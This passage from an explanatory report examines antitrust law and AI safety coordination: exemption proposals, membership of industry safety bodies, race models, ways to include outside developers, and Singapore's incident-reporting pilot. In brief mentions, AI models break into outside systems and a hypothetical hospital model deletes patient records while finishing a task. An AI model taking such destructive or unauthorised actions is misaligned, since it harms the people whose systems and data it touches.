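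To get past an early motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs need facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. They also have to show a loss, such as paying the same price for a worse model than they would otherwise have had. That may be difficult if the companies kept releasing better models. No ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

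Even if the suit fails, it gives executives a reason to be careful about what they say in public. The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to set out terms for ending a price war with its only rival. An AI company that announces it will pause if its competitors do makes a similar conditional offer, though about safety instead of price. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the FTC's rule, but the agency's chairman has already said he is suspicious.

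### Guidance or an exemption

Felstead makes the most careful case for changing the law. He argues that legal uncertainty discourages even cooperation that courts would allow, because a cautious company weighs a legal bill it is sure to face against a safety benefit it must share with everyone. He would let Congress protect limits on output if they were demonstrably linked to a specific danger and went through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The Banks–Schiff bill does require a specific danger, but its secret notices and open-ended delays do not meet his other conditions. He also rejects any general exemption for AI companies.

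The evidence that the law discourages cooperation is mixed. Anthropic has repeatedly asked regulators to clarify what developers may do together, which suggests that its lawyers see a problem. But the six FMF members found a legal route for exchanging jailbreaks, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, all without an exemption. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, believes companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. He writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Companies can therefore credibly cite fear of antitrust law as a reason not to agree to a pause, but not as a reason to withhold jailbreaks from each other.

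Hovenkamp favors building a good standards body over passing new legislation. He thinks legislation is too political and too slow to keep up with AI, and that courts already give well-run standards bodies broad freedom. His solution needs no new law, but outsiders must be able to challenge the body. It also gives developers no legal protection if they want to stop at once because of a danger that no standard yet describes.

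Like Felstead, Hanley and Rao want safety talks to continue, but they reject an exemption. They disagree with him mainly about whether the companies need special protection to hold the talks.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities needs special protection. The most common answer in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was to reject a formal exemption but welcome guidance from the agencies. Two of the experts it quotes suggested business review letters. One of them wanted prompt replies and warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". At least one expert was open to an exemption, and one preferred to regulate AI directly because the leading developers had shown they could not be relied on to control its risks.

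The Chamber does not name the experts, so readers cannot tell whether any of them advise AI companies. Their arguments are still useful, particularly one expert's objection to letting the agencies weigh safety against competition. The expert wrote that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids this, and that an agency that accepted safety as a justification would soon hear many other worthy justifications. The expert still favoured guidance, because the agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

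That flexibility is also a weakness, because the agencies can withdraw guidance, as they did with the old guidelines in 2024. Guidance describes what the agencies intend to do, but it does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. If the Justice Department had approved a slowdown in advance, the four subscribers could still have sued, and only an exemption from Congress would have given the companies a defence.

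## What happens when some developers stay outside?

Even a generous antitrust exemption would help only companies that want to cooperate. Several developers of powerful models belong to none of the main safety bodies, and some of them release open weights, which anyone can download and run. A voluntary body cannot make them join, so its value depends on what it can achieve without them.

### Who is in and who is out

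No body covers the whole field, and membership overlaps in odd ways:

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA's founders | White House accord | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, as of early August |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | Not reported |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | No | No | Yes | Not reported |
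| Mistral | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No | Not reported |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | No | No | No | Not reported |

Two companies from outside the FMF joined the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon are missing from the list of signatories in Deutscher's (2026) *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The largest gap is the Chinese developers in the last row. They make many of the best open-weight models, which in December 2026 trail the leading closed models by some months.

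That lag is short enough that the FMF's own definition of "frontier" covers them. But the leaders hold back some of their strongest models, so the full gap may be wider than the gap between publicly available models.

SAFA might apply its standards to outsiders without admitting them. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear open-source developers would have little part in drafting those standards. SAFA could test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, because anyone can download it. But it could do so only after the release, when nobody can recall the copies.

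### How few members are enough

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, because each can benefit from the result without helping to pay for it. Small groups have an advantage. Suppose a centre for testing AI agents would cost $100 million a year and save the industry $400 million in accidents. A developer that received 30% of the saving would gain $120 million, so it would pay for the centre even if nobody else contributed. If 40 developers shared the saving equally, each would gain $10 million and none would pay for the centre alone.

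Olson expected the largest members of a small group to carry more than their share of the cost while smaller members benefited without doing their part. He thought larger groups need a reward that only contributors receive. The exchange run by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) offers such a reward, because a company must sign the agreement to get the warnings. By this reasoning, the FMF can survive without Cohere or Mistral.

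The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed themselves, some of them for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight features that the long-lasting ones tended to share. They had clear boundaries and rules that suited local conditions, and users had a say in changing those rules. Monitors answered to the users, and penalties started small and grew with repeated or serious offences. Users had easy access to ways of settling disputes, and the government accepted their right to organise. Larger systems were made up of small groups inside bigger ones.

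The FMF has clear boundaries, and its members make its rules. It has published no account of monitoring and no scale of penalties. Ostrom's evidence suggests it will need both monitoring and graduated penalties if sharing becomes a burden for its members.

Unlike the villagers in her cases, who can protect a pasture by keeping strangers' cattle off it, AI companies can't protect themselves from outsiders by excluding them from an exchange. An outsider that doesn't receive the warnings can still cause an accident that harms the public and discredits the members.

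### A race with more or fewer teams

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied how rivals affect each other's caution in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Their mathematical model describes teams racing to build a decisive AI, under these assumptions:

- Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
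- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and the disaster is equally bad for everyone.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. If it is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If it is 1, the team would as soon have a disaster as see a rival win.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then chooses s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

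Now suppose every team knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). So it will cut its precautions and overtake unless s is at most Δ/e. This limit falls as the lead shrinks, so the leader has to take fewer precautions to stay ahead in a close race.

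There is also a case in between, in which each team knows only its own capability. The model's equations give these chances of disaster when e is 0.5:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 4 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 4 teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 68% | 19% | 36% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 61% | 23% | 39% |

In every column, the danger is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, which is the paper's best-known result. But developers know about their own models, so the realistic comparison is between the bottom two rows. When μ is 2, capability matters more relative to cutting corners, and learning about rivals raises the danger slightly. When μ is 1, learning about rivals lowers the danger, because a team that can see it is well ahead no longer has to guard against an unseen rival.

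The model therefore justifies care in sharing news of capabilities, but not a ban on sharing it. A broker could describe the danger and how to test for it while removing anything that shows how far ahead the sender is, as competition law already encourages. Warnings about jailbreaks reveal little about anyone's position in the race, so the model gives no reason to restrict them.

The formula for the leader also shows why the outsiders' lag matters. If the FMF's members agreed among themselves to be careful, the relevant lead would be their lead over the best outside developer. With e at 0.5, they could maintain complete safety only if that lead were equal to at least half the speed they would gain by dropping every precaution. Nobody has measured whether a lead of some months is that large.

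The model is greatly simplified, with one race, one winner, one chance of disaster and no agreements between teams. In 2026, however, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into outside systems, although none of the four companies had won the race.

### When cooperation is stable

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, doubted that the race to develop AI must have an end point. Companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, and being first may be worth less than they think, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The paper counts a company as cooperating if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, even while it competes hard on everything else.

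They name five conditions that make such cooperation more likely: the companies trust each other, they gain a lot if all cooperate, they lose a lot if none do, a company that cooperates alone loses little, and a company that exploits the others' cooperation gains little.

Sharing jailbreaks with an outsider meets most of these conditions. If Anthropic warns Cohere about a jailbreak and Cohere never shares one in return, Anthropic has lost some staff time and Cohere's product is safer. The main difficulty is that Anthropic must trust Cohere not to leak an unpatched flaw.

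Having some developers outside weakens a joint delay much more than it weakens an exchange of warnings. If Google holds back a model and DeepSeek does not, Google loses customers and DeepSeek gains ground, so Google risks a lot by trusting a company it cannot inspect. The two would still share the gains from success and the losses from a catastrophe, but the temptation to break the agreement is strong.

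Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which profit from speed too, do not all race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies. A law can impose that expense on every company that sells in a country, including those that would never join a consortium. But AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so strict rules in one country may send development elsewhere.

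### Ways to bring outsiders in

The simplest response to developers staying outside is to admit them. The FMF plans to open its exchange to non-members, and SpaceXAI or Cohere could join on much the same terms as the six current members. Chinese developers would be harder to admit. Three FMF members reportedly use the forum to share information about Chinese companies they suspect of copying their models, and admitting Chinese developers would bring in some of those companies. Export controls might also limit what American members could tell Chinese ones.

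Open-weight developers would also get less from the exchange. When OpenAI learns of a jailbreak, it can update its hosted system for all users. A developer whose model people have already downloaded can fix only the next version, and users can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. Shared tests to run before release would help such a developer more than warnings afterwards.

Customers can put pressure on companies that no consortium can reach. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to certify their factories under ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, which gave suppliers that had ignored the standard a reason to adopt it. Banks and hospitals could likewise refuse to buy AI from developers that had not passed an independent audit. Deutscher reports that the start-up AIUC has already developed a standard for such audits, with input from AI companies and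 more than 250 executives at Fortune 500 firms.

A purchasing rule works poorly on a free download, because there is no sale to refuse. Cloud companies could partly solve this, since many customers pay them to run open models instead of buying their own hardware. Microsoft and Amazon added DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud services in January 2025, within days of its release. Each could require the developers of the models it hosts to publish safety tests. They would have to decide separately, since a joint refusal to host a competitor's model could be an illegal boycott.

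Outsiders could also form their own bodies, and companies that belong to both groups could pass warnings between them. Amazon and Microsoft are well placed to do this because both belong to the FMF and, as SiliconANGLE reports, contributed software to the Open Secure AI Alliance. If the alliance's proposed incident exchange opens, they could learn of a failure through it and alert the FMF. Passing warnings from the FMF to the alliance would depend on the FMF's confidentiality terms, which are not public.

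China has its own industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works closely with the government. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed its safety commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. These promises resemble those that Western companies and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI made in Seoul earlier that year.

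Similar promises make it easier to agree on shared tests, but they do not guarantee good conduct, as the low scores of DeepSeek and the Western signatories show. The Chinese alliance also does not appear to have a channel for exchanging incident reports with the FMF. The two bodies could start with a channel only for urgent warnings, such as an alert about an agent spreading between computers in both countries. Neither side would have to reveal how it builds its models.

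### Singapore's proposal to collect reports from users

All these methods depend on developers or their customers joining a programme. On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed also collecting reports from people who use AI. He spoke at an online meeting hosted by Norway and Finland and involving 22 countries and the European Commission, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

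Wong pointed out that most of what anyone knows about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers. Yet governments and businesses also encounter serious failures and near misses, and existing rules don't require them to report many of these. He suggested that interested countries first agree on categories of incident and what each report should contain. They would then look for a secure way to collect and exchange the reports, and find out what works before considering anything larger. His precedent was aviation's study of near misses.

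Suppose a hospital in Singapore runs an open-weight model on its own computers, and the model deletes patient records while trying to finish a task. The developer would probably never hear of it. Matias and Zhang make the same point about open-weight models in general, and recommend that reporting cover everyone involved in deploying a model. Under Wong's plan, the hospital could report the failure, and a hospital in Finland could then check its own system, whether or not the developer belonged to any consortium.

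User reports have weaknesses too. A hospital may not know which version of a model it was running or whether its own software caused the fault, and it has no access to the developer's test records. It may also fear lawsuits as much as a developer does. The exchange would catch failures after a model was in use, but would miss most of those that happen inside a developer's laboratory.

The plan is voluntary and at an early stage. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) notes that Finland and Norway promised expert-level talks but did not set a timetable or say that the pilot would go ahead. Wong wants smaller groups of countries to lead the work and build on existing efforts, which would let a few begin without waiting for Washington or Beijing. He had asked for much more on 12 October, when he called for a global watchdog that could audit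 AI systems (Zaidi, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*, 2026).

### Does partial coverage reduce the risk or move it?

Supporters of a partial body can argue that a few companies have the most capable frontier models and serve most of the people who use such models. Fixing a mistake in Google's test environment does not cause one at Mistral, so the number of accidents prevented rises roughly in proportion to the body's coverage. If the FMF's members account for 90% of accidents and its exchange prevents half of those, it prevents 45% of the total.

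Deliberate misuse is different, because criminals can switch models. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to get help with an attack, 900 of them on members' models and 100 on outsiders'. Attempts succeed 10% of the time on members' models and 50% of the time on outsiders', so 140 succeed in total. A shared defence then cuts the members' rate to 2%. If nobody switches, only 68 attempts succeed. If half of the 900 move to outsiders' models, 284 succeed, about twice as many as before the defence. The defence reduces the total only if fewer than 150 of the 900 attempts, or one in six, move.

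The example assumes that outsiders' models are as useful to a criminal as members' models. If outsiders' models are some months behind, a criminal who switches to one gets less help, and defenders have had those months to fix the flaws that the leading models can find. Partial coverage therefore delays the danger even where it does not remove it. This benefit disappears as outsiders catch up, unless their safeguards improve as well.

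Models from developers outside the FMF are already good enough for some attacks. According to Matias and Zhang, researchers at the University of Toronto built a computer worm in June 2026 that changed its tactics as it moved between machines. It used freely available models that need no outside server. No agreement among the FMF's six members could have kept those models from an attacker.

Nobody has published figures on how often criminals switch models. The FMF's members can see attempts on their own models fall after they add a safeguard, but cannot see whether the same people have gone elsewhere. Reports from users and victims, of the kind Wong wants to collect, could show whether attacks using outsiders' models rose at the same time.
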